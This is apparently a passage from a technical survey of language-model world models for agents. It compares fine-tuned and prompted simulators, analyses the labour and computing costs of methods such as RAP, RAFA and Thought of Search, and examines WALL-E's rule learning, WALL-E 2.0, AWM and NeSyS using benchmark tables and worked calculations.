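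Only the Qwen team has directly compared a prompted simulator with a trained one for this purpose. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on about 4,000 simulated office and computer tasks, then tested it on two benchmarks of similar tasks.

| Simulator used for training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, prompted | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion | 69.7 | 55.0 |

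The trained simulator was clearly more useful than Qwen3.6-Plus, but Qwen3.6-Plus was a weak baseline, scoring only 50.81 on AgentWorldBench. GPT-5.4, or the same 397-billion-parameter model without the extra training, would have been a better baseline.

Accurate imitation didn't always help the agent. When Qwen-AgentWorld simulated software tools without special instructions, the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a tool-use benchmark, fell slightly from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the prompt described the environment's hidden state and included instructions to introduce errors and withhold some results. Even the trained simulator therefore needed a detailed prompt to be useful. The instructions in that prompt came from records of real tool use.

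Every model predicts worst in web search, where the top score is 37.82, yet training in simulation produced its largest gain there. Qwen-AgentWorld simulated a search engine for invented worlds, such as one with a made-up ranking of smartphones in 2029. Its snippets hinted at the answer without stating it, so the agent had to open pages and combine several sources. After this training, the agent's score on a test of collecting information from the real web rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine for the same early period reached 45.6. An invented world has no true facts for the simulator to get wrong, so its output only has to be consistent with itself.

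Learning to predict can also make a model a better policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes world models and policies as making the same kind of prediction with different targets. After the Qwen team trained an agent only to predict environment responses, its success rate on a set of terminal tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and it improved on six other benchmarks. Its predictions while reasoning about its own actions were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. The experiment had no control group given the same amount of reinforcement learning on another task, so part of the gain may come from extra practice at reasoning.

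### Where fine-tuning wins, and by how much

Fine-tuning helps most clearly in environments with fixed rules, fixed wording and plenty of records. In the household, laboratory and adventure games, it beats the best prompted model by 21 to 26 points of exact accuracy, though some of that gain comes from matching the environment's phrasing. The margin is about 8 points in the online shop. It is largest for software tools, at 49 points, but the fine-tuned model still gets half of the responses wrong, which makes it a poor basis for planning.

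The advantage of fine-tuning nearly disappears when one model has to cover many kinds of computer environment. On a test that favoured the trained model, training on ten million records raised the large model's score by about four points and put it less than half a point above the best prompted competitor. In the science games, prompted GPT-4 does much better than the small trained model whenever something changes.

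Prompted models have also improved since these tests. The newest in the five-environment comparison date from 2025, and those in AgentWorldBench have stronger successors. Better models should make fewer of the kinds of mistakes that Wang and colleagues found, such as miscalculating the temperature of a bath, because avoiding them takes reasoning and general knowledge. But a better model still can't infer that ALFWorld ignores the command "pick up pillow 1", or which pyjamas a shop has in stock. Someone has to put those facts into the training data or the prompt, or the agent has to find them out itself.

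## Are these methods labour-intensive and inflexible?

The fine-tuned models that predicted household and laboratory games almost perfectly had learned from tens of thousands of recorded attempts. The prompted models did much better when someone gave them the rules. Both kinds of preparation take work, and in an appendix to the WALL-E paper, Zhou and colleagues treat this as a reason to look for another approach. They write that the five standard methods "often require extensive fine-tuning or rely heavily on human-crafted prompts", and conclude that the methods are labour-intensive and inflexible.

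The passage's conclusion that these methods are labour-intensive and inflexible depends on two unstated premises. The methods are labour-intensive only if people do a large part of the fine-tuning or prompting, and inflexible only if people must repeat that work for each new environment. Either premise can be false while the other is true. A method that takes a week of computing may need little human time, and a team might spend months building a simulator and then reuse it for years.

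Zhou and colleagues give no figures to support this criticism, and neither they nor the papers behind the five methods measure working hours. WALL-E's comparisons with rival agents count tokens, dollars and rounds of replanning, which mostly reflect computing. But the papers describe the material that people had to prepare, which gives a rough idea of the labour.

### What people prepared and what machines produced

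| Method | What people wrote or labelled | What machines produced | What a new kind of environment needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2WM | Goals for household activities, sentence templates, the planner's reward, four question formats, the VirtualHome simulator | Plans, random wandering, training questions with answers | A simulator, goals, templates and more training |
| Xie and colleagues | Prompts for a five-step procedure, annotated examples for two of the steps, prompts for matching lists to the state | About 40,000 actions with preconditions and effects, the filtering, every match | New prompts and examples, another corpus and more training |
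| LLM-MCTS | Lists of rooms and furniture, two prompts, tests for goals, the VirtualHome rules that the planner uses | Guesses about positions, suggested actions | New lists and prompts, and either a simulator or handwritten rules |
| RAP | Definitions of state, action and reward for each kind of problem, prompts with worked examples, Blocksworld's rules for valid moves | Proposed actions, predicted states, most of the scores | New definitions, prompts and rewards |
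| RAFA | Prompts for three roles, a condition for using new feedback | Plans, predictions, scores, summaries of failures | New prompts, a new condition, and an environment that allows failed attempts |

Both fine-tuning methods were mostly automated. Xiang and colleagues did not need people to label their training questions, because the simulator's records already contained the answers. For example, a program that logs every room a plate passes through can print the plate's path. Training GPT-J does not seem extensive, since it took less than four hours on one consumer graphics card.

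Xie and colleagues probably saved a lot of human work by having GPT-4 write the cooking corpus. If a person needed two minutes to write the preconditions and effects of one action, 40,000 actions would take about 1,330 hours, or 33 working weeks. Two minutes is a guess, but even at 30 seconds per action the work would take about eight weeks.

The criticism that these two methods are labour-intensive confuses training with human labour. It applies more to the work done before training. E2WM took its activities and goals from RobotHow and its physics from VirtualHome, both built by other people. RobotHow also supplied human-written plans for household activities, which the researchers used as the answer key in 407 planning tests. A team that wanted to use the same method for a hospital ward would have no such knowledge base and perhaps no simulator, and building them could easily take longer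 than everything in the E2WM row of the table. The GLIMO experiments suggest that a rough simulator might be enough, but somebody would still have to write it.

The cooking method avoids this work because it needs no simulator, but without one it can't find mistakes automatically. For one test of the corpus, Xie and colleagues had five people judge each of 30 actions, and they recruited a new group for every test. If the judges' 93% acceptance rate holds for the whole corpus, about 2,800 of its 40,000 actions have faulty preconditions or effects, and finding them all would mean checking every action. Generating data with a language model replaces most of the writing with a smaller amount of checking, as long as the team can tolerate the errors it misses.

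The finished prompts are short and quick to type, but working out what to put in them takes longer. RAP's Blocksworld prompts contain four solved puzzles, and the LLM-MCTS prompt for positions contains three examples. The papers include little about the attempts that failed. Xie and colleagues designed a five-step procedure because, in preliminary experiments, GPT-4 had the relevant knowledge of actions but did not reliably apply it when writing plans. Hao and colleagues compared several combinations of rewards and several rules for picking the final plan. This trial and error takes skill, and it is the best support for the claim that prompting is labour-intensive.

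The objection that these methods are labour-intensive would also apply to WALL-E, because Zhou and colleagues wrote separate prompts for proposing rules, refining them and turning them into code, and modified an existing set of action definitions for Minecraft.

### Computing cost is a separate question

Tree search is expensive to run, and this is easy to mistake for a labour cost. Katz and colleagues estimated how many calls to a language model various planning methods would make on the same four sets of problems. By their analysis, RAP makes

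LT + bLT

calls per problem, where T is the number of search rounds, L is the greatest length of a plan, and b is the number of actions that the search considers in each state. The second term counts one call for every predicted state. For Blocksworld they used T = 10, L = 16 and b = 5, which gives 160 + 800 = 960 calls for one puzzle.

Thought of Search, an alternative to these methods, uses GPT-4 only to write two short programs, one that generates the next states and one that checks whether the goal has been reached.

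| Problems | Projected calls for RAP | Average calls for Thought of Search | Time to search all the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 502 puzzles | 482,000 | 3.8 | 0.56 to 9.7 seconds |
| PrOntoQA, 4,000 questions | 1.44 million | 2.6 | 2.16 to 2.53 seconds |
| Game of 24, 1,362 puzzles | 245,000 | 2.2 | 1.92 to 6.83 seconds |
| Small crosswords, 20 puzzles | 12,000 | 3.8 | 5.5 to 346 seconds |

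The figures for RAP are projections, and nobody ran it with these settings. They assume that every Blocksworld search looks 16 moves ahead, although that is the length of the longest plan in the set. With a limit of six moves, the same formula gives 360 calls, but the gap is so large that this correction hardly matters. The projection also has RAP generating almost four times as many states as the Blocksworld puzzles contain, so the search would repeat predictions it had already made.

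Katz and colleagues estimate that running RAP on all four sets would cost about $14,000 at 2024 prices for GPT-4-turbo, or roughly $6 per Blocksworld puzzle. They also cite a time of about seven seconds per GPT-4 call, so a single puzzle would take almost two hours if the calls ran one after another. Nobody would have to watch, so none of this is labour, but a two-hour wait would be a serious problem for a household robot planning a small task.

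It is also possible to reduce computation without redesigning the world model. *Tree of Thoughts* searches, which are closely related to RAP, normally ask the language model to rate each candidate step. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) skips many of those ratings by using the probability the model gave each step when proposing it. The method has a proven limit on the number of states it expands. With a fixed budget of calls, it matched or beat the usual search algorithms in three domains, including Blocksworld.

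Thought of Search uses less computing partly because it requires more human attention. Katz and colleagues assume that a person who can judge the code works with GPT-4 until both programs are right. The mistakes were often easy to fix, such as changing the original state instead of a copy, but only someone who can program would spot them. The paper counts the exchanges with GPT-4 but doesn't report how long the person spent on them.

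Suppose an engineer takes an hour to write the code and costs $60. At the projected price, that would pay for running RAP on about ten Blocksworld puzzles, so writing the code is cheaper for anyone with more than about ten to solve. If calls became a hundred times cheaper, the break-even point would rise to about a thousand puzzles.

The comparison is unfair for the crosswords, because Katz and colleagues gave their search ten candidate answers for each clue, always including the correct one, while the *Tree of Thoughts* method had to produce its own. Finding words that fit a clue is most of the difficulty of a crossword, and it is the part that depends on general knowledge. The equivalent in a kitchen would be a program that applies the rules for opening fridges perfectly but needs someone else to list the places where the apple might be.

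### When set-up work pays for itself

Whether a method takes too much labour depends on how often people will reuse the result. Let B be the hours of human work that a method needs once, and A the hours it needs for each environment. The total for n environments is

L(n) = B + nA

Suppose an automated pipeline that generates training data takes 100 hours to set up and 5 hours per environment, while a set of prompts that an engineer rewrites each time takes 10 hours to set up and 20 hours per environment. These numbers are invented, since the papers provide none.

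| Environments | Pipeline, 100 + 5n hours | Prompts, 10 + 20n hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 30 |
| 3 | 115 | 70 |
| 6 | 130 | 130 |
| 12 | 160 | 250 |

The two methods break even at n = 6, which is the difference in set-up hours (90) divided by the difference in hours per environment (15). This point is sensitive to the hours per environment. If the pipeline needed 15 hours for each new environment instead of 5, the break-even point would be 18. If each environment also needed a new simulator that took 60 hours to build, the pipeline would never break even.

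Changes to the rules add more work. Suppose each environment changes twice, and each change takes 4 hours with the pipeline, to gather new data and check the retrained model, but only half an hour with the prompts. The totals become 100 + 13n hours for the pipeline and 10 + 21n for prompting, so prompting takes fewer hours for up to eleven environments. Frequent changes can therefore make prompting less laborious even for a team that works in many environments.

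We can't work out B and A separately from the published experiments. The main experiments on E2WM, the cooking method and LLM-MCTS each built a model for a single setting, and with n = 1 we can see only the sum B + A. A reader who sees all this preparation may reasonably call the method laborious, but most of it might never need repeating. RAP was applied to three kinds of problem and RAFA to four, which makes it easier to see what people had to redo.

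### What people have to redo

A method can work well when a robot moves to another home but badly when it moves to a hospital, which is a much larger change. The entries below are inferences from how each method works, assuming it were used in a household.

| Method | Another home with the same rules | A child lock on the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| E2WM | A description of the relevant objects | A changed simulator, new records and more training |
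| Xie and colleagues | A new starting state | A corrected list of preconditions, or new examples and more training |
| LLM-MCTS | An edited list of rooms and furniture | A change to the planner's rules |
| RAP | A new starting state | A sentence in the prompt, and a change to any program that lists valid actions |
| RAFA | A new starting observation | Nothing from a person, if the agent can safely fail and learns from the failure |

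All the methods can adapt to a new home because they take a description of the current situation as input. A different arrangement of objects needs no new training and at most a little editing. The results for fine-tuned models in unfamiliar ALFWorld homes support this.

The methods differ more clearly in how they handle the lock. A person can edit the cooking method's plain-English lists, but can't find and correct an entry for fridges in a fine-tuned model's weights. LLM-MCTS is a prompting method, but the rule is in its planner rather than its prompts. How easily a method handles a changed rule therefore depends less on whether it uses fine-tuning or prompting than on where the rule is stored and whether a person can edit it there.

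RAFA does best on this test because the failed attempt itself enters the prompt. But unlike with the other methods, the agent has to make the mistake in the environment before it can adapt. This is harmless when a door stays shut but riskier when a robot heats an empty pan.

It is largely true that all five methods are labour-intensive and inflexible when applied to a new kind of environment. Hao and colleagues present RAP as a general framework, and it uses the same search code for block puzzles, school mathematics and logic. But for each of these, they had to decide again what a state is, what counts as an action and how to score a step, and then write new prompts.

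Similarly, RAFA's loop of planning, acting and remembering stayed much the same in four environments, but the condition for using new feedback differed between the Game of 24, ALFWorld and Tic-Tac-Toe. A person has to set RAFA up for each new environment, though it can then learn there without help.

Code has the same limits, though it can transfer well between closely related problems. Katz and colleagues note that the program GPT-4 wrote for the Game of 24 needs only a minimal change to its goal test to work for Countdown, a version with other targets. Adapting it to Blocksworld would take more than a small change.

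### When a fixed prompt leaves out what matters

Everything in the last table assumes that someone can describe the state in a prompt. That is reasonable for a kitchen with 100 objects, but a company's computer systems may contain millions of records, and the result of an action can depend on any of them.

In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) argue that world models for such systems usually fail because a program has to choose the contents of the prompt in advance. The program retrieves or summarises some records, and the language model predicts from those alone. If the decisive record is missing, the model has to guess. Their method, agentic world modelling (AWM), lets the model look things up while it predicts. It can read a file, list a folder's contents or run an approved query, but it can't change anything.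 It can also run short Python programs. For example, to predict the result of replacing a word in a long document, it can fetch the document and use Python to make the replacement in a copy.

The advantage of looking things up in stages is easy to see when one record points to the next. Suppose an agent wants to issue a refund. The customer's record gives an account, the account gives a policy, and the policy gives an exception that decides whether the refund will go through. If each of these three steps could lead to any of ten records, there are 10³ = 1,000 possible paths. A model that reads one record at a time needs at most four reads. Li and colleagues prove that a program which must choose all its records in advance needs at least

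(1 − δ − 1/β)·Kᴰ

reads, where K is the number of possibilities at each step, D is the number of steps, δ is the accepted error rate and β is the length in bits of the information at the end. With δ = 0.1 and β = 10, that comes to 800 reads. The proof assumes that nothing but reading a record reveals which one comes next. A program written by someone who knows that refunds depend on exceptions could follow the same trail without a language model, at the cost of that person's time.

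In the experiments, an agent tried whole sequences of actions inside the world model and then carried out the most promising one. The table gives success rates in percent with GPT-5.4, for one and 16 simulated attempts. The comparison method, SIMIA, is a prompted world model.

| Tasks | SIMIA, 1 attempt | SIMIA, 16 attempts | AWM, 1 attempt | AWM, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 40.00 | 50.00 | 60.00 | 82.00 |
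| τ-bench, retail | 5.26 | 10.53 | 49.12 | 77.19 |
| AppWorld, hardest level | 1.55 | 6.20 | 37.60 | 53.88 |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 1.79 | 4.46 | 25.89 | 34.82 |

Across all models and settings, AWM outscored SIMIA by about 40 points on average. It outscored a trained world model by about 12 points in the settings where both had results. Extra attempts barely improved SIMIA's results in retail, as expected if its simulated shop lacked the records the agent needed. AWM also uses Python and more computing for each prediction, so missing records may not explain the whole difference.

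These results support the charge that prompts with fixed contents are inflexible, and they also suggest a remedy. When a customer's address changes, AWM can read the new one without anyone editing a prompt or retraining a model. Instead, people have to define read-only tools for each system and check them for side effects. The approach also suits software better than physical settings such as kitchens, because a program can read a database without altering it, while a robot has to open the fridge to see what is inside. Queries also won't reveal a lock that nobody recorded.

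### Adding a small model that is easy to retrain

Another way to make a changed rule easier to handle is to leave the language model as it is and put the environment's rules in a much smaller model. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) uses a neural network with fewer than 100,000 parameters, which learns from true transitions. The language model still reads the goal and chooses the actions.

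The environments are networks of linked items, such as a workflow in which some tasks must wait for others. Each item is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. Before every step, the small model predicts what the available actions would do and how risky they are, and a summary of this goes into the language model's prompt. The language model picks an action and predicts which items will change. A program then compares the two predictions with the formula

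C = items that both predict will change / items that either predicts will change

If the language model predicts that tasks 3 and 7 will change and the small model predicts that only task 3 will, C is 1/2. When C is low, the language model is given the disagreement and has to revise its prediction or action.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini on four benchmarks, adding the small model cut the share of wrong predictions about items from 17.6% to 3.5% and raised token use by about 20%. The success rate was 100% with or without the small model, so these tests provide no evidence that better predictions led to better plans. The figures also cover only the episodes that ran to completion. On a harder task, following links through a database of facts, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2% and token use rose by about 75%. The language model's predictions were still wrong 79.7% of the time.

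The paper's larger gains, such as a rise in success from 66.8% to 83.8%, come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. Song and Cai tuned the program on five real episodes, and it overestimated token use by a factor of three to four. In tests with the program, a small model that predicted 84.3% of transitions correctly helped the agent almost as much as one that predicted 99.2% correctly, with success rates of 76.8% and 77.1%. If this result held up with real models, a team could save labour by collecting fewer transitions for each environment.

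A network of this size trains quickly, so a new rule would take little machine time, but it would still require new data. Song and Cai used 500 training tasks and 100 validation tasks for each benchmark, and the true transitions came from the benchmark's own program. People also had to decide what the items, links and actions were. In the cost model above, this design mainly lowers the hours for a changed rule, while the hours for a new kind of environment stay about the same.

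### Handing the human work to a language model

Much of the work in the first table is writing short texts and simple programs, such as templates, prompts, lists of valid moves and scripts that convert a simulator's output. Coding agents could plausibly write most of this today. If they do, a 2024 criticism about handwritten prompts is now much weaker, but experiments so far have covered only parts of this work.

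Language models can do some of the human work these methods need. GPT-4 wrote the training data for the cooking method, and a language-model agent wrote it for GLIMO. Language models can also write the rules in a prompt. In the text-game tests by Wang and colleagues, rules that a language model had extracted from the games' code helped GPT-4 about as much as rules from a human expert. This saves the expert's time wherever code for the environment exists, but then one could often run the code instead of asking a language model to imitate it.

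The clearest evidence concerns transition programs. Cao and colleagues used tests to automate the feedback in Thought of Search. GPT-4o then needed an average of 2.0 calls to produce the Blocksworld programs, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini needed 10.0. When a person gave the feedback, GPT-4 needed 3.8. With automated feedback, using a weaker model adds a few calls rather than the hours of an engineer's time it might have added before.

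Cao and colleagues still need a human expert to supply the tests. For the Game of 24, these include examples of finished and unfinished states, such as a list containing only 24 (finished) and a list containing 24 and 1 (unfinished). They also include some correct next states, such as 24 or 2 from the numbers 6 and 4. An optional check rejects obviously impossible steps. For instance, each move combines two numbers into one, so the new list must be exactly one number shorter than the old one.

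Writing such tests takes far less effort than writing the programs, and the examples often come with the problem description. But someone still has to know the right answer. That is easy for a puzzle with published rules. For the fridge, the test would check that the door stays shut when pulled while the lock is on, and nobody can write that test until they find out there is a lock.

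## Learning the missing rules from experience

In WALL-E, which Zhou and colleagues propose as an alternative to the five methods they criticise, the agent learns rules from its mistakes. The language model predicts whether each action will succeed, and the agent tries it. The model then writes general rules that would have prevented its wrong predictions. The method does not retrain the model. Zhou and colleagues assume that the model already contains most of the relevant knowledge, so a few extra rules should be enough to correct its remaining errors.

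### From a wrong prediction to a rule

Each round of learning has five steps:

1. A program compares the predicted result of every action with the real one. It checks only whether the action succeeded and ignores the other details of the next state.
2. The language model reads the record of real transitions and proposes new rules in English.
3. It checks all the rules against the record, then corrects or drops any that conflict with it.
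4. It rewrites each rule as a short Python function. The function takes a state and an action, and returns a verdict, an explanation and a suggestion.
5. A program runs the functions on the recorded transitions and discards any that give a wrong verdict. From the rest, it keeps a small set that corrects as many of the language model's errors as possible.

The prompt for new rules limits them to conditions under which an action fails and excludes rules about a specific item or tool. In Minecraft, the final set had six rules, including that crafting fails without enough materials and that mining fails if the tool is not in the inventory. The agent practised on three tasks per round, and the set stopped changing after four rounds, or about 12 tasks.

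### Choosing a small set of rules

The last step is a *maximum coverage* problem. A rule covers an error if it gives the right verdict on a transition that the language model got wrong. The program looks for the largest value of

Σ y_j − λ Σ x_i, subject to y_j ≤ Σ x_i a_ij for every error j

Here x_i is 1 if the program keeps rule i and 0 otherwise, and a_ij is 1 if rule i covers error j. The constraint lets y_j equal 1 only if at least one kept rule covers error j. Each kept rule incurs a small penalty λ, so keeping a rule that covers no additional errors lowers the total.

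Suppose the language model predicted that four mining actions would work, but all of them failed. It has proposed three rules. Rule A is that mining fails if the tool is unsuitable for the material. Rule B is that it fails if the tool is not in the inventory. Rule C is that a wooden pickaxe cannot mine iron ore.

| Failed action | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine iron ore with a wooden pickaxe | Covers | – | Covers |
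| Mine diamond with a stone pickaxe | Covers | – | – |
| Mine diamond with a wooden pickaxe that the agent lacks | Covers | Covers | – |
| Mine iron ore with a stone pickaxe that the agent lacks | – | Covers | – |

With λ = 0.01, A alone scores 3 − 0.01 = 2.99, A and B together score 4 − 0.02 = 3.98, and all three together score 3.97. The best choice is therefore A and B.

WALL-E chooses its set of rules with a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most errors not yet covered. It starts with A, which covers three errors, then adds B, which covers the fourth. It stops there because C would cover no new errors.

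Coverage alone would be a poor test because a rule predicting that every action fails would cover all four errors but also reject every action that works. WALL-E avoids this by first discarding any rule that wrongly predicts a recorded transition, although a bad rule can still remain if the record contains no counterexample.

### How a rule changes a plan

The agent uses *model-predictive control*, a kind of look-ahead planning. In Minecraft, GPT-4o writes the plan and also acts as the world model that checks each step. A step scores 1 if the world model predicts success and 0 if it predicts failure. If a rule contradicts GPT-4o's prediction, the rule overrides it. The agent then receives the explanation and suggestion, and revises the plan before acting.

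In the paper's main example, the agent tries to get a diamond. The world model predicts that a step for mining iron ore will work, but the step fails in the game. The language model uses the record to write a rule that mining fails if the tool is unsuitable for the material. With this rule, the world model rejects a plan that relies on a stone pickaxe, and the agent switches to an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamond.

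The rule's code sends GPT-4 a question about whether the tool is appropriate for mining that object in Minecraft, and accepts only "True" or "False". The code contains no list of tools and materials, so the fact that diamond requires an iron pickaxe still comes from a language model. The rule adds a check that the model had not reliably made by itself. This works well in Minecraft, which people have written about at length, but it would fail in a game where the model's information about tools is wrong.

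### What the rules added in Minecraft

Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on 24 tasks, four at each of six difficulty levels. They removed the rules and the world model separately to see how much each contributed.

| Rules given to the agent | World model | Average success | Replanning rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 37% | 35.4 |
| No | GPT-4o without rules | 38% | 33.5 |
| Yes | None | 61% | 23.1 |
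| No | GPT-4o with rules | 69% | 15.8 |
| Yes | GPT-4o with rules | 67% | 16.6 |

Adding a prompted world model without rules raised success by one point, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o was checking plans it had written itself, so it probably missed the same problems both times. The result is a reason not to use an uncorrected language model to check its own plans, but it doesn't show that prompted world models are useless in general. RAP, for example, used its predicted states in a search that also compared them with the goal.

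Most of the improvement came from the rules rather than the world model. Giving the rules to an agent without a world model raised success by 24 points. Putting them in the world model instead added another eight points. Three-quarters of that gain came from the gold tasks, where success rose from 33% to 69%, while success on the iron tasks fell from 67% to 63%. With only four test tasks per level, this is modest evidence that rules work better in the world model than in the agent's prompt.

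The rules also handle chance badly. One of the six is that gathering fails whenever the light level is below its maximum, and it comes with the suggestion to wait for more light. Zhou and colleagues explain that gathering at night often fails because of hostile creatures but sometimes works, and that their method typically treats such cases as failures. The method cannot represent an action that fails only some of the time, such as opening a fridge door that jams one time in twenty.

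### Tokens and speed of learning

WALL-E used fewer tokens per task than the two main competing methods, DEPS and GITM. DEPS has a language model explain failures and revise the plan. GITM stores successful attempts and puts the most similar one in the prompt.

| Method | Average success | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | 37% | 93,561 | $0.65 |
| GITM | 54% | 74,639 | $0.51 |
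| WALL-E | 69% | 60,349 | $0.41 |

Calls to the world model use extra tokens, but WALL-E replans less often, so it uses fewer tokens overall on the harder tasks only. On the wood tasks, it used about 23,000 tokens and GITM about 10,000.

The averages may also make WALL-E look more efficient than it is. Zhou and colleagues assigned the maximum token count to every failed task, so failing less often is enough to lower a method's average. The averages exclude the tokens used to learn the rules.

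On ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, Zhou and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% for both WALL-E and RAFA, the agent that adds its experience to its prompts. The RAFA paper reports a higher rate for RAFA, 99% (133 of 134). WALL-E did better on tasks with two objects, at 100% against 82%, but worse on cooling and examining objects. WALL-E learned faster, reaching 95% after six rounds, when RAFA was still behind. It also learned its rules on separate training tasks, and they carried over to new ones, whereas RAFA improved by retrying tasks it had failed.

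### What people still had to prepare

For Minecraft, the team adapted seven actions from an existing programming interface and from GITM. A single "mine" action, for example, digs down to a given depth and keeps mining until the agent has the required amount. Using WALL-E on a real robot would require similarly reliable actions for opening doors and picking up plates, and building those actions could take far longer than writing rules.

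ALFWorld already had suitable actions, but the team had to write scripts that convert its dialogue into structured states. Those scripts limit what WALL-E can learn, because the states have no field for a child lock. If the lock is sometimes on and sometimes off, no rule based on these states can distinguish the two cases until someone adds the field.

The three long prompts for proposing, refining and coding rules are easier to reuse because they are templates with a slot for the environment's name. The coding prompt also has a slot for examples of the input format. In the formula L(n) = B + nA, most of the work on the prompts is part of B, the work done once, while the work on the actions and scripts is part of A, the work needed for each new environment.

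WALL-E automates finding and writing the rules. The final sets contained six rules for Minecraft and 11 for ALFWorld, most of them obvious to anyone who knows the environment. One ALFWorld rule is that the agent can't take an object while it is holding another. An expert could write 17 such rules in an afternoon, but discovering which ones the language model needs would take longer, so automation saves more than an afternoon's work. It would save the most work in an environment whose rules nobody knows yet.

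### WALL-E 2.0 and worlds with strange rules

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the successor, *WALL-E 2.0*, in Mars, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft in which ordinary knowledge can mislead. In some of its worlds, cows shoot arrows, trees yield iron or making a table requires diamonds.

WALL-E 2.0 adds two kinds of record. A *knowledge graph* lists what each item requires or consumes, which the agent learns by trying to make it. A *scene graph* lists where the agent has seen things. The language model turns both graphs and the rules into code. One learned function looks up a tool's ingredients in the knowledge graph instead of querying GPT-4, which matters when the recipes differ from Minecraft's. WALL-E 2.0 relies less on the language model's own knowledge than the original WALL-E did, and the survey by Li and colleagues lists it under both structured and executable-code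 world models.

The rewards below mostly count achievements, such as making a pickaxe, with small adjustments for health. ReAct does not learn between episodes, and IfR learns rules but stores them in English.

| What differs from the normal game | ReAct | IfR | WALL-E | WALL-E 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 7.7 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
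| Recipes and resources | 5.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Terrain and recipes | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Survival and recipes | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Average of the seven altered worlds | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

WALL-E 2.0 has the best average and leads clearly when only one thing has changed. When two have changed, IfR does better in all three worlds, though only slightly in one. With terrain and survival both altered, even ReAct scores higher than WALL-E 2.0. The differences in these harder worlds are small compared with the spread across the nine trials, but they don't support the idea that learned rules help most in the strangest environments. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their simple rules can't capture more complex mechanics.

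The ablation shows the same pattern as in Minecraft. An agent without a world model earned 3.6 on average, and adding a prompted world model without learned knowledge raised the average only to 3.8. Giving the learned knowledge to the agent raised the average to 5.5, and putting that knowledge in the world model raised it to 6.7.

Selecting the rules was essential. With pruning, the agent earned a reward of 4.3 from a single rule, but without it the reward was 1.5, less than half of what the agent earned with no rules. A language model can easily propose plausible rules that are wrong or conflict with each other, so automatic rule learning needs a reliable way to reject them.

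In ALFWorld, WALL-E 2.0 reached a 98% success rate after four rounds, compared with 95% for the original WALL-E, a difference of about four tasks. Some of its learned rules are sensible advice about where to search, and so part of a policy, although the system presents them as predictions. One is that "go to" fails if the agent is empty-handed and has already explored the destination without seeing the object it wants. Walking there would work, but it would waste time. The higher success rate is therefore not purely a result of better predictions.

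WALL-E 2.0 removes little of the manual work. The team needed no conversion scripts for Mars only because the benchmark provides structured states and a ready-made set of actions. They still used scripts for ALFWorld. The method also still has three long prompts, with one for building the knowledge graph replacing the one for refining rules.

Neither paper tests what happens when a rule changes after the agent has learned it. If a family removes the child lock, the world model would still apply the learned rule that the door won't open and reject any plan to open it, so the agent might never find out that the rule is out of date. Occasionally trying something the rules forbid would fix this, if the attempt is safe.

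### Newer ways to apply learned corrections

WALL-E's original rules and their later versions reach the agent partly as text, which a weak language model may ignore. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, avoid this with a method called NeSyS, which applies the rules directly to the model's probabilities. (This is a different Zhao from the one behind LLM-MCTS, and the team includes two of WALL-E's authors.) The language model assigns a probability p_i to each candidate next state, and every rule scores the candidate, usually between −1 and 1. The system then chooses the candidate with the largest value of

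p_i · exp(γE_i), where γ = 1 + ln(p_max / p_min)

E_i is the weighted sum of the rules' scores, and p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest probabilities among the candidates. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the fridge door opening and 0.3 to it staying shut, which makes γ 1.69. A rule about the lock, with a weight of 1, scores the first outcome −1 and the second 0. The first outcome's score falls to 0.6 × e^(−1.69), or 0.11, so the system predicts that the door stays shut. This choice of γ ensures that one full penalty moves even the most probable candidate below an unpenalised candidate with the lowest probability.

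To learn the rules, a program groups similar errors that the model made on a set of practice questions, and GPT-5-mini writes a Python function for each group. The system keeps a function only if it raises accuracy on the same questions, so the rules may fit them too closely. The system also fine-tunes the language model, mostly on transitions that the rules don't cover. The table gives average accuracy on separate multiple-choice test questions about the next state in ScienceWorld, WebShop and PlanCraft, a Minecraft-style crafting game.

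| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| Rules in the prompt, as in WALL-E | 60.2% | 66.3% |
| Feedback from code in the prompt, as in WALL-E 2.0 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| NeSyS | 82.7% | 83.7% |

Rules in the prompt had no effect on these small models. The partly fine-tuned versions that received them would have averaged 61.0% and 66.6% without rules. This result counts against putting rules in a small model's prompt, but WALL-E used much larger models, which follow instructions better.

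Almost all of NeSyS's advantage over full fine-tuning comes from WebShop, where it scores about 92%, compared with 47% for full fine-tuning. On the other two environments combined, it leads by about five points with Llama and is level with Qwen. The WebShop prompt also contained two example rules supplied by people, one of which was that clicking "buy now" fails if the page has no such button. The team had created some of the test questions by inserting this kind of premature purchase, so a person had supplied part of what the method was supposed to discover.

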